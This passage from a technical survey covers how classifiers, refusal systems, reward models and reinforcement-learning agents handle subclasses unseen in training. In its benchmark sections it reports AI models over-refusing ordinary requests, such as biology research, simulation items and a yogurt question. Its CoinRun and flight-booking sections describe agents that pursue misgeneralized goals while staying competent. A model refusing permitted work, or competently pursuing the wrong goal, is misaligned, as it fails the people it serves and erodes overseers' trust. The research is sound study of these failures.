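| Features learned without the extra loss | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Weights not scaled | 21.7 | 24.8 |
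| Old labels' weights not frozen | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Training on all the subclass photos so far | 49.7 | 42.8 |

Letting the old labels' weights change was nearly as bad as plain fine-tuning, even though the features were fixed. The network still computed the same features for an ape, but training had changed the weights that turned them into the label "ape". Most of the forgetting in this experiment therefore happened in the last layer.

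Knowe still misclassified almost half of the final test photos. By the last round every subclass had its own label, so Xiang and colleagues no longer tested the coarse ones. Research on this version of the problem continues, for example in *Hyperbolic Coarse-to-Fine Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025).

Some of this forgetting would be easy to repair in practice. A developer who knows that gibbons are apes can write a lookup table that returns "ape" whenever the network outputs "gibbon". The table doesn't help with apes whose subclass has no label yet, so the network must still output "ape" for those.

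### Relabel the old photos or label new ones?

Lin and colleagues assume that the developer keeps all the old data and knows which new labels belong under which old ones. They measure accuracy only on the newest labels, so forgetting matters less than how the developer spends the labelling budget. A developer who can afford to label $N$ photos can put finer labels on $N$ old photos or $N$ new ones.

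The comparison of the two choices used CIFAR-100 (20 labels split into 100), iNaturalist (123 biological orders split into 810 species) and Mapillary's street scenes (66 labels revised into 116). The first two columns show accuracy, and the Mapillary column shows the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct ones, all in percent.

| Training data | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | Mapillary |
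|---|---|---|---|
| Old photos, relabelled | 65.3 | 71.3 | 29.1 |
| New photos only | 65.8 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| New photos, plus old ones with coarse labels | 70.4 | 84.3 | 31.4 |
| Both sets with fine labels, at twice the labelling cost | 71.3 | 84.5 | 31.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should always label new photos. The first two rows support this only weakly, since the results are close. In a larger Mapillary run with 9,000 photos per period, relabelling did slightly better (35.0 against 34.1), though they ran each Mapillary experiment only once. The third row supports their conclusion better, because a developer who labels new photos still has the old ones, and their coarse labels are useful.

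Suppose an old photo says "dog", and the network gives it probabilities of 0.40 for "Persian cat", 0.35 for "poodle" and 0.25 for "terrier". There are two ways to use the old label. One is to add up the breeds, so that "dog" gets 0.60, and apply the usual penalty to the sum:

$$-\ln \sum_{b \in \text{dog}} p_b = -\ln 0.60 = 0.51.$$

This trains the network to move probability from cats to dogs without specifying the breed. The other method trains the network on its own prediction of the breed. Its top prediction here is "Persian cat", but the old label excludes cats. Removing them and rescaling gives 0.58 for "poodle" and 0.42 for "terrier".

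On iNaturalist, guessing labels for the old photos while ignoring their coarse labels raised accuracy from 73.6% to 79.6%. Training on the coarse labels with a separate last layer gave 83.0%, and combining the two methods in the "dog" example gave 84.3%. The combined result nearly matches the result with fine labels on everything, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the fully labelled version could also improve if it used the hierarchy.

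They also assume that old and new photos cost the same to label, and they leave out the cost of collecting new ones. Leaving out that cost is reasonable for a fleet of cars that records video anyway, but less so for a hospital that has to wait for patients with a rare disease.

With new iNaturalist photos, refitting only the last layer on frozen features gave 50.8%, training from scratch gave 65.7%, and fine-tuning the old network gave 73.6%. Features learned for orders were a good starting point for species, but they needed further training. Freezing them did no harm in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, probably because one photo per subclass is too little to improve them.

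Real revisions can combine splits with other changes. Mapillary also merged some old classes, and it divided a catch-all "void" label into classes such as traffic islands and temporary barriers. On Mapillary, adding up the new labels' probabilities to recover the old label did no better than using a separate last layer. *CLEO* (2024), a later formulation motivated by self-driving cars, also reports that methods designed for adding classes have shortcomings when classes change.

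### A subclass that never gets its own label

Adding up the breeds has a weakness when some subclasses never receive fine labels. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, give the example of two merged collections of ship photographs. One labels some ships "container ship", while the other, which contains all the bulk carriers, uses only the label "cargo ship". For a photo of a bulk carrier, the penalty depends only on the total probability of all cargo ships, so the network can divide that total among the types in any way. Only types such as "container ship" appear as fine labels, so the network assigns the probability to them and labels the bulk carrier a container ship.

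The usual method assumes that labels are coarsened at random, meaning that every subclass under a coarse label is equally likely to receive only the coarse label. Let $q_\ell$ be the probability that a photo of subclass $\ell$ gets only the coarse label $y$. Then

$$P(\text{label } y \mid x) = \sum_{\ell \in y} q_\ell\, P(\ell \mid x).$$

If every $q_\ell$ is the same, it factors out of the sum as a constant and doesn't affect training. But if container ships have $q = 0.9$ and bulk carriers have $q = 1$, a coarse label is weak evidence that the ship is a bulk carrier, and the usual method ignores that evidence.

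Arbor adds an output for "cargo ship, type unknown". It estimates one value $\hat{q}$ for all the subclasses that have some fine labels, and gives a photo labelled "cargo ship" the penalty

$$-\ln\Bigl(p_{\text{unknown}} + \hat{q}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\Bigr).$$

With $\hat{q} = 0.9$, calling a ship with only the coarse label a container ship adds 0.11 to the loss, while leaving its type unknown adds nothing. Photos labeled "container ship" instead favor naming the type. Suppose a share $c$ of the photos that look like a given ship have only the coarse label. The best probability for "unknown" is then $(c - \hat{q})/(1 - \hat{q})$, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0 for container ships, where $c$ is 0.9, and 1 for bulk carriers, where $c$ is 1. A separate part of the network, called a gate, computes this probability so that the unknown type doesn't compete directly with the named ones.

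Mohammad and Younis tested Arbor by removing all the fine labels from one subclass under each coarse label, and 90% of the fine labels from the other subclasses. The table compares Arbor with the best of seven classifiers that use the hierarchy, chosen separately for each cell. For subclasses without fine labels, the correct answer is the coarse label. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | No fine labels: Arbor | No fine labels: best of seven | Some fine labels: Arbor | Some fine labels: best of seven |
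|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85 | 14 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 76 | 17 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Aircraft | 83 | 17 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 81 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 68 | 35 | 59.4 | 64.6 |

The gains on the first three datasets are very large, but the last two columns overstate how well Arbor would work in use. They are based on each network's most probable subclass, whereas its final answer may be only the coarse label. On the four smaller datasets, Arbor named the exact subclass 4.6 to 16.5 points less often than the best of the seven. A ship that Arbor labels only "cargo ship" may therefore still be of a named type.

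The advantage also shrank on more natural data. When Mohammad and Younis merged two real bird collections, Arbor recognised 94.1% of the species without fine labels, compared with 93.2% for the next-best method. On iNaturalist's own coarse labels, Arbor scored 49% and an older method scored 56%, possibly because people give coarse labels to photographs that are hard to identify, whatever the species.

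Arbor also needs a list of every subclass and training photographs of the unnamed ones. It classifies photographs of a subclass missing from the list as one of the known subclasses. None of the four main experiments here tests an unseen subclass, because the coarse training data included photographs of every subclass.

### What happens to the action

These experiments measure whether a network learns the new labels, and some also measure whether it keeps the old ones. None of them covers the action tied to the old label.

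Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "if a bus has stopped, slow down and pass with care". Its engineers then split "bus" into "school bus" and "city bus". The car should wait when a school bus has stopped, since children may be crossing in front of it. The car meets 100 stopped buses, 10 of them school buses, and correctly identifies 9 of the school buses and 85 of the city buses. Its accuracy is 94% on the new labels but 100% on the old one, since it still recognises all 100 as buses.

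| Rule after the split | School buses handled correctly | City buses handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unset: the rule mentions only "bus", which the network no longer outputs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Inherited: both new labels keep the old rule | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Changed: the car waits for school buses | 9 of 10 | 85 of 90 |

The unset row is for a car that drives on normally when it has no rule. If it stopped instead, it would handle all the school buses correctly but get stuck behind 90 city buses. The network's accuracy on the labels is the same under all three rules. Counting correct actions can also be misleading, because the inherited rule gets 90 right and the changed rule 94, but the car passes ten stopped school buses under the inherited rule and one under the changed rule.

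A rule written for the old label may not suit every new subclass, even though the old labels themselves are still correct. Every old photo marked "bus" does show a bus, so Lin and colleagues could safely use such labels when training on the finer ones. But if the person who wrote the rule for buses was thinking only of city buses, the rule is no evidence about what to do near a school bus, and more training on the old data won't show what to do either. The same problem arises with a catch-all label. If a car's software ignored everything marked "void", and a new "traffic island" label split off from it inherited that rule, the software would ignore traffic islands too.

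If the classifier can answer "bus, type unknown", as Arbor does for ships, the car needs a third rule for that answer. Waiting would be the safest choice, but if the classifier often gave this answer for city buses, the car would spend a lot of time waiting behind them.

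## Unseen subclasses of harm and preference in language models

Engineers write a separate rule for what a self-driving car should do when it labels something a "bus". Language models, by contrast, often learn labels that already carry approval or disapproval. A moderation classifier marks text as safe or harmful, and a platform usually blocks whatever is marked harmful. Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests itself. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. If any of these systems misjudges a new subclass, it therefore also treats that subclass wrongly.

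### Uneven results within "harmful"

Developers often test refusal with collections of unsafe requests, but these can contain few requests on some topics. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud across ten earlier collections. It divided unsafe requests into 44 topics, with ten requests each, and tested 56 models. A small language model, fine-tuned on human judgements, classified each answer as giving substantial help or not.

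On average, the models helped with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models answered most requests for legal advice, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all ten. GPT-4o helped with 30% of requests overall, but it refused every request for sexually explicit content and answered most requests for advice on adult topics.

A refusal rate reflects both what a model recognises and what its developer wants refused, so these differences don't always mean that a model failed to recognise a subclass. Earlier GPT models mostly refused to give advice on adult topics, and Xie and colleagues link the change to a new OpenAI policy that permits it. Each topic also has only ten requests, so one answer changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

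Moderation classifiers are easier to assess against a written policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on material based on Instagram's rules. Their average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful cases caught, was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also found large gaps when it tested moderation of AI-generated images. OpenAI's system caught 68.6% of violent images, 14.9% of self-harm images and 4.3% of hateful ones. A lower cut-off might have caught more self-harm images, and since 93.3% of the system's self-harm alerts were correct, some extra false alarms would have been acceptable. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't have worked for hateful images, where the AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. These systems were probably trained mainly on real photographs, so some of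 the failures may be due to the images being artificial rather than to the kind of harm.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the opposite error, refusing safe requests. It has 250 safe questions of ten types that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" It also includes 200 similar questions that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

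Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and 96% of those made safe by an explicit context, such as a video game. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 60%. GPT-4 refused only 6.4% overall, but 52% of questions about the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, which act as a shortcut.

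Newer models do much better on this test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe questions. But the questions have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier blocked a further 17.4% before they reached the model, so retraining only the model would leave most of these errors in place.

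Models can still refuse many more requests on specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research requests, and three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused more of these benign requests (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%), so general caution about risk doesn't explain its pattern of refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 3.8% of the benign requests.

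*GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate environments in text. Four Claude models refused 41% to 80% of its items, nearly always citing restrictions on cyber content, while the providers of the other 16 models blocked none. Some of the items may have touched on security, so not every refusal was necessarily a mistake.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome did. This is a clearer mistake, because the order of the options can't make the question harmful.

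### Withholding a category of harm

None of these tests controls which harms a system was trained on. Few experiments remove a whole category from training and then test on it. In one of the clearest, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small classifier to label prompts "safe" or "unsafe", then trained another version without any prompts from four randomly chosen topics. The table gives F1 scores on those topics, in percent.

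| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The label "unsafe" extended almost perfectly to three of the four withheld topics, a much better result than in most of the image benchmarks. However, the training data still included topics very similar to some of the withheld ones. For example, it kept "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which is very similar to the withheld topic of disinformation. Copyright violations, the fourth topic, had no obvious counterpart in the training data. This fits the coverage explanation, but four topics are too few to establish it.

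The copyright result may be worse than the F1 score suggests. The dataset's description implies that the test prompts for each topic were all unsafe. If so, there could be no false alarms, and precision would be 100%. An F1 of 87.3% would then mean that the classifier caught about 77% of the copyright prompts, and an F1 of 62.2% would mean that it caught about 45%. The perfect score for violence would also be less impressive, because a classifier that called every prompt unsafe would get the same score.

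False alarms depend heavily on the training data. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the same classifier on all the topics, it wrongly flagged 5.6% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 40% when they trained it on a different collection of prompts.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) gave a language model labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. With enough examples of two other kinds of unwanted text, spam and negative sentiment, the model blocked over 98% of toxic text without any toxic examples. However, toxic text is usually negative, and the model had very probably been trained on toxic text in pretraining, so toxicity was not new to it.

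Another approach is to detect when a harm is new. *ProGuard* (2025) trains a model to decide whether a risk fits any category on its list and, if none fits, to propose a name for a new one. A person could then decide how to treat the new category before the system applies an old rule to it.

### Refusal learned from one topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a chatbot to refuse on one topic and tested it on others. They wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about an election. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests alone. The results, in percent, were as follows:

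| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful political requests (the trained topic) | 9.47 | 84.75 |
| Gives unsafe answers on three general harm tests | 26.26 | 0.14 |
| Refuses XSTest's safe questions | 2.00 | 74.00 |

After the extra training on politics, the model also refused about three quarters of the safe questions. Much of the improvement in the second row may therefore have come from refusing almost anything that looked risky, rather than from learning a general concept of harm. The other harms also weren't new to the model, since it had given safe answers to most of those requests before the extra training.

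The repair was to add pairs of prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. For example, a request for a misleading leaflet about a tax could be paired with a request to explain the tax. On new pairs, this cut wrongful refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. If every political request in training is refused, the data fit both "refuse politics" and "refuse manipulation". Adding a harmless political request that is answered rules out the first rule. The new pairs were also political, however, so the result doesn't show that the boundary improved on other subjects.

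### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference in scores gives the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the softmax function for two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

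Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of preferences and tested them on other datasets in the same broad category ("helpful" or "harmless"). They first trained a small model on human choices, then used its judgements to train a larger one. The table shows how many points more accurate the larger model was than the smaller one in two cases, the second of which used a method that keeps the larger model's features close to their pretrained values.

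| Training data | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless, ordinary training | +1.48 | RAIL: +0.52 |
| HelpSteer3, features kept close | +0.33 | UltraFeedback: +4.69; Anthropic Helpful: −2.61 |

A gain on familiar data was therefore a poor guide to the gain on other data. But these figures don't measure the seen-unseen gap, because the dataset changed for the smaller model too. The datasets also differ in prompts, writing style and labelling instructions, so a drop in performance may not come from an unfamiliar kind of preference.

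In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide a more direct comparison. They trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and tested how often each model picked the answer that people had found more helpful. The model trained on helpfulness did so 72.6% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 49.5%, which is about chance, and the one trained on both 68.2%. Helpfulness and harmlessness are different standards, so this is a harder test than extending one standard to a new topic.

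*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that common benchmarks don't control what reward models were trained on. This is partly why clean tests on unseen subclasses of preference are scarce. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on varied preferences, and the best chose correctly between two answers 69.97% of the time. This shows that varied preferences are difficult for the models, but it doesn't show which preferences were new to them.

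A reward model can also extend a preference too far. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model trained on harmlessness rewarded a chatbot for refusing to describe the health benefits of yogurt, while a second reward model penalised the same refusal. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, but the first model evidently rewarded it even when the request was harmless.

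How far a preference extends may depend on what is preferred. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model to prefer harmful advice on everyday subjects such as careers and home safety. This preference carried over to general questions of a different kind, but a preference for polite answers, taught with the same training settings, did not.

### One score for two groups

In the examples so far, a better reward model could in principle have used the text to tell the subclasses apart. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information that matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input.

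They give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Some students have low incomes and would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% have high incomes, and the two groups value two possible answers as follows:

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average value |
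|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Essay tips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Information about the grant is worth more on average, but 80% of students choose the essay tips. The reward model fits that percentage by scoring the tips higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. A chatbot trained to maximise the score would give everyone essay tips, including the students who need the grant.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. If low-income students valued the grant information at 2 instead of 10, its average value would be 0.4 and the essay tips would be the better choice. Yet every student would make the same choice as before, so the data would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone.

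They show that when there are more than two answers, a reward model ranks each by its average share of wins against the others, provided that people compare every pair equally often and the model can assign any scores. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a third answer can change the order of the first two. Suppose 60% of students prefer essay tips, then grant information, then a link to a college's website, while 40% prefer grant information, then the link, then essay tips. Grant information wins 40% of comparisons with the tips and 100% with the link, an average of 70%. The tips win 60% of comparisons with each of the other answers, so they rank below grant information even though most students prefer them to it.

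Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means catering to a small group with extreme preferences. In the college example, a developer could instead let the chatbot ask about a student's finances and include the reply in the reward model's input. The reward model could then score the grant information differently for each group.

To find out whether something is missing, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculated

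$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}.$$

A low $r^2$ means that much of the variation comes from something outside the text. In one version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined without a record of which standard each person had used. The drop correctly reflects that information is missing, but it doesn't identify what is missing. The developer of the college chatbot would still have to work out that the students disagreed because of their incomes.

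## Is a subclass failure a failure of goal or of capability?

A chest X-ray network that misses an untreated collapsed lung may be unable to detect the collapse, or it may detect it but give more weight to the absence of a chest drain. AI safety researchers draw a similar distinction for systems that act. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim, while in capability misgeneralization it loses its competence. A competent system with the wrong aim may need only a little more training to correct, but until then it can do more harm than one that has stopped working.

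### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that choose actions) on many such levels and then moved the coin, which in effect created an unseen subclass of levels. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward.

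Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a trained agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right reached it in 55.50%. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the score barely changed when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

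More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. In the version by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins throughout the level. The coverage explanation predicts the same kind of gain, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original failure was one of goal or of capability.

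Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing anything. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was heading for some target, and the other is that it was following a fixed set of responses with no target. If $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the path under these two explanations, goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but, on average,

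$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tested this on a small grid. For a program that walked reliably to the goal's old position, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it had a target. For one that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### What counts as a capability

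Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count it as capable if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a system from scratch. They call this definition provisional.

Their simplest example is an assistant that learns which flights a customer, Alice, prefers. It gives each flight the score

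$$s = \theta_{\text{cost}}\,\text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\,\text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}}\,\text{night}$$

and books the flight with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. Both sets fit her past choices, because each time she took a direct flight and every alternative had a stop. Now suppose she has to choose between two direct flights:

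| Direct flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 4, by day | −4 | 4 |
| Costs 8, at night | −11 | 10 |

The assistant books the expensive night flight, which Alice would like least. Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization because changing the weights would correct it. But the assistant lacks the capability to pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that and no choice of weights could make up for it.

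The last layer of a network combines features in the same way, so by analogy, weighting the features wrongly is a failure of goal and lacking them is a failure of capability. The distinction is less clear for a real network, because the definition doesn't specify how many labelled examples quick tuning can use.

Another of their cases is closer to an unseen subclass. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, by asking for the value of each unknown and then answering. The model also did well with one or three unknowns, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The answer was correct, and the unnecessary question fits the rule "ask at least one question first".

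### Does a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition can apply to a classifier, even though it only computes a label from an image, because it doesn't require a goal inside the system. They consider a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well. Their examples include image classifiers, such as a skin-lesion program that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. They list its intended goal as detecting tumours, its actual goal as detecting rulers, and its capability as "image feature detection".

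Almost any image network has that capability, including one that can't tell a tumour from a mole. By their own definition, a failure of goal requires the program to be capable of detecting tumours. So the example shows that the program followed a wrong rule, but not that it had the features for the right one.

Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, and say that failures of goal and capability are hard to separate in supervised learning. We can watch a CoinRun agent dodge obstacles on its way to the wrong place, but a classifier outputs only a label, so a wrong label is our only evidence about both its goal and its capability.

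Goal and capability aren't cleanly separate, even in agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible description of behaviour, but points out that judging a target also takes capability, because the agent has to work out whether and how it could reach that target. Similarly, a network can't give the right weight to a small lung collapse that it can't detect.

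The distinction between goal and capability failures is still useful for judging risk. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. A classifier has less scope for harm, but a consistent wrong rule can be worse than no rule. If a hospital's software ranked every collapsed lung already treated with a drain ahead of every untreated one, the untreated patients would wait longer, on average, than if the order were random.

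Sometimes neither "failure of goal" nor "failure of capability" fits, because the training labels were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal people give a system is an imperfect substitute for what they want. A network that classifies a worn joint as "normal" because many worn joints were labeled that way in training has learned the labels it was given, so its error is a case of misspecification.

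### Finding the rule behind the errors

The best evidence that a network has learned a wrong rule comes from cases where the rule's output differs from the label. The table compares three rules a network might use to decide whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

| X-ray | Intended rule | Drain rule | Detects only large collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large collapse, with a drain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
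| Small collapse, no drain | Yes | No | No |
| No collapse, drain still in place | No | Yes | No |
| No collapse, no drain | No | No | No |

A network that relies on the chest drain to detect a collapsed lung and a network that can't detect small collapses both miss untreated patients, so even consistent errors on those patients don't show which problem a network has. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs X-rays in which the lung has recovered but the drain is still in place.

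The chest X-ray network from the hidden stratification study can't have relied on drains alone, because it still did much better than chance on cases without a drain. It may have used both the drain and real signs of a collapsed lung, but detected those signs only some of the time. In that case, the network had both a failure of goal and a failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues tested rival rules in CoinRun in a similar way. The coin had always been next to the wall at the right-hand end, so the agent could have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go right". To distinguish the two, they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The agent's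 actions and its estimates followed different wrong rules, so a test of one would not have revealed the other.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds two checks before attributing a low score to a wrong goal. It measures how well the agent does on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same behaviour, and how well the agent achieves the substitute on the other levels. In one game, agents need keys to open chests, and at most three chests are within reach. An agent that carries more than three keys has probably learned to value the keys themselves. A researcher could check a classifier similarly by confirming that it is accurate on images where the intended and suspected rules give the same answer, and then counting how often it follows the suspected rule on the rest.

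Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network is following a rule. The network that did so badly on unseen big cats may have been guessing, or it may have consistently called them "cat", so researchers need to look at the wrong labels it gave. They should also state the suspected rule in advance and test it on new images, because with enough attributes to choose from, some rule will fit almost any set of mistakes.

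The DivDis paper (Lee et al.) suggests another approach that needs no new labels. Visualisation software can highlight the part of an image that most affects a network's answer, and a person can check whether it is the right part. A highlighted drain would be good evidence of a shortcut, but a highlighted lung would be harder to interpret, since the network could rely on the lung and still be unable to detect a small collapse.

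### What a successful refit proves

If a new last layer can separate hairless dogs from birds using the network's existing features, the network seems to have had the capability but used it badly. On BREEDS, refitting the last layer recovered 58% to 81% of the accuracy lost on unseen subclasses. This suggests that much of the failure lies in how the network uses its features, as Kirichenko and colleagues argue for rare groups.

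The reply is that the new labels add information. In the hairless dog example, the features easily separate the hairless dog from both furry dogs and birds, but a last layer can group it with either, and only the label determines which grouping is correct. Refitting on Living-17 used 34 new subclasses with about a thousand photographs each, or roughly 34,000 labels, so its success doesn't show that the network had already learned that gorillas are apes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* finds that refitting brings no clear gain when the new examples are as unbalanced as the old ones, which also suggests that the examples matter more than the refitting.

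Researchers could measure how much the labels contribute by refitting the last layer on wrong ones, such as "butterfly" for every gorilla. If the network learned "butterfly" as easily as "ape", the original result would show only that its features distinguish gorillas from other animals. If it needed far fewer photographs to learn "ape", training had already placed gorillas closer to the other apes than to butterflies.

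The fewer labels a repair needs, the better the evidence that the system was already close to the right rule. Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair a CoinRun agent with a single yes-or-no answer. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. An algorithm called ACE used this experience to propose two goals that both fitted the training levels: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. ACE illustrated each goal with an image, and a person chose between them. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

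An agent can't learn what a coin looks like from one answer, so it must have learned this from its earlier training and unlabelled experience. This supports the view that the problem was mainly choosing between goals. But the comparison favours ACE, because its agent trained on levels with moved coins and the standard agent didn't. ACE is also proprietary, and the company that owns it took part in the test. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

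Refitting the last layer can also raise accuracy without removing the wrong rule. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* found that on medical images it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the network remained susceptible to shortcuts. A failed refit doesn't show that the network lacks the needed feature, since earlier layers may hold it.

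### Confidence fits both explanations

High confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show that a network has a definite but mistaken rule, because a network that can't detect a relevant feature can be even more confident. In the hairless dog example, the network with a weight of 3 on fur and 1 on legs gives the dog a 0.88 probability of being a bird. A network that can't detect legs could do equally well in training with a weight of 4 on fur alone, and it would give the dog a 0.98 probability of being a bird.

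Low confidence is ambiguous too. With weights of 2 and 2, the network detects both fur and legs, but the two signals cancel out and the probability is 0.5. A network could also give 0.5 because none of its features responded to the image. The overconfident networks in the benchmark tests may have been following a wrong rule, missing features, or both.

Disagreement between networks is more informative. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the functions disagree. If the system requires unanimity, it may ask too often, and if it takes a weighted average, the result may depend heavily on the initial weights. Agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because separately trained networks can all learn the same shortcut. But if two networks fit the training data equally well and disagree about a hairless dog, the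 data didn't determine how to label it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for agents. Suppose two goals favour the same behaviour in every training situation, but in some new situation the best behaviour for one is very bad for the other. Then some fully competent agent behaves perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. The proof does not establish how likely training is to produce such an agent.

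### When nobody has settled the label

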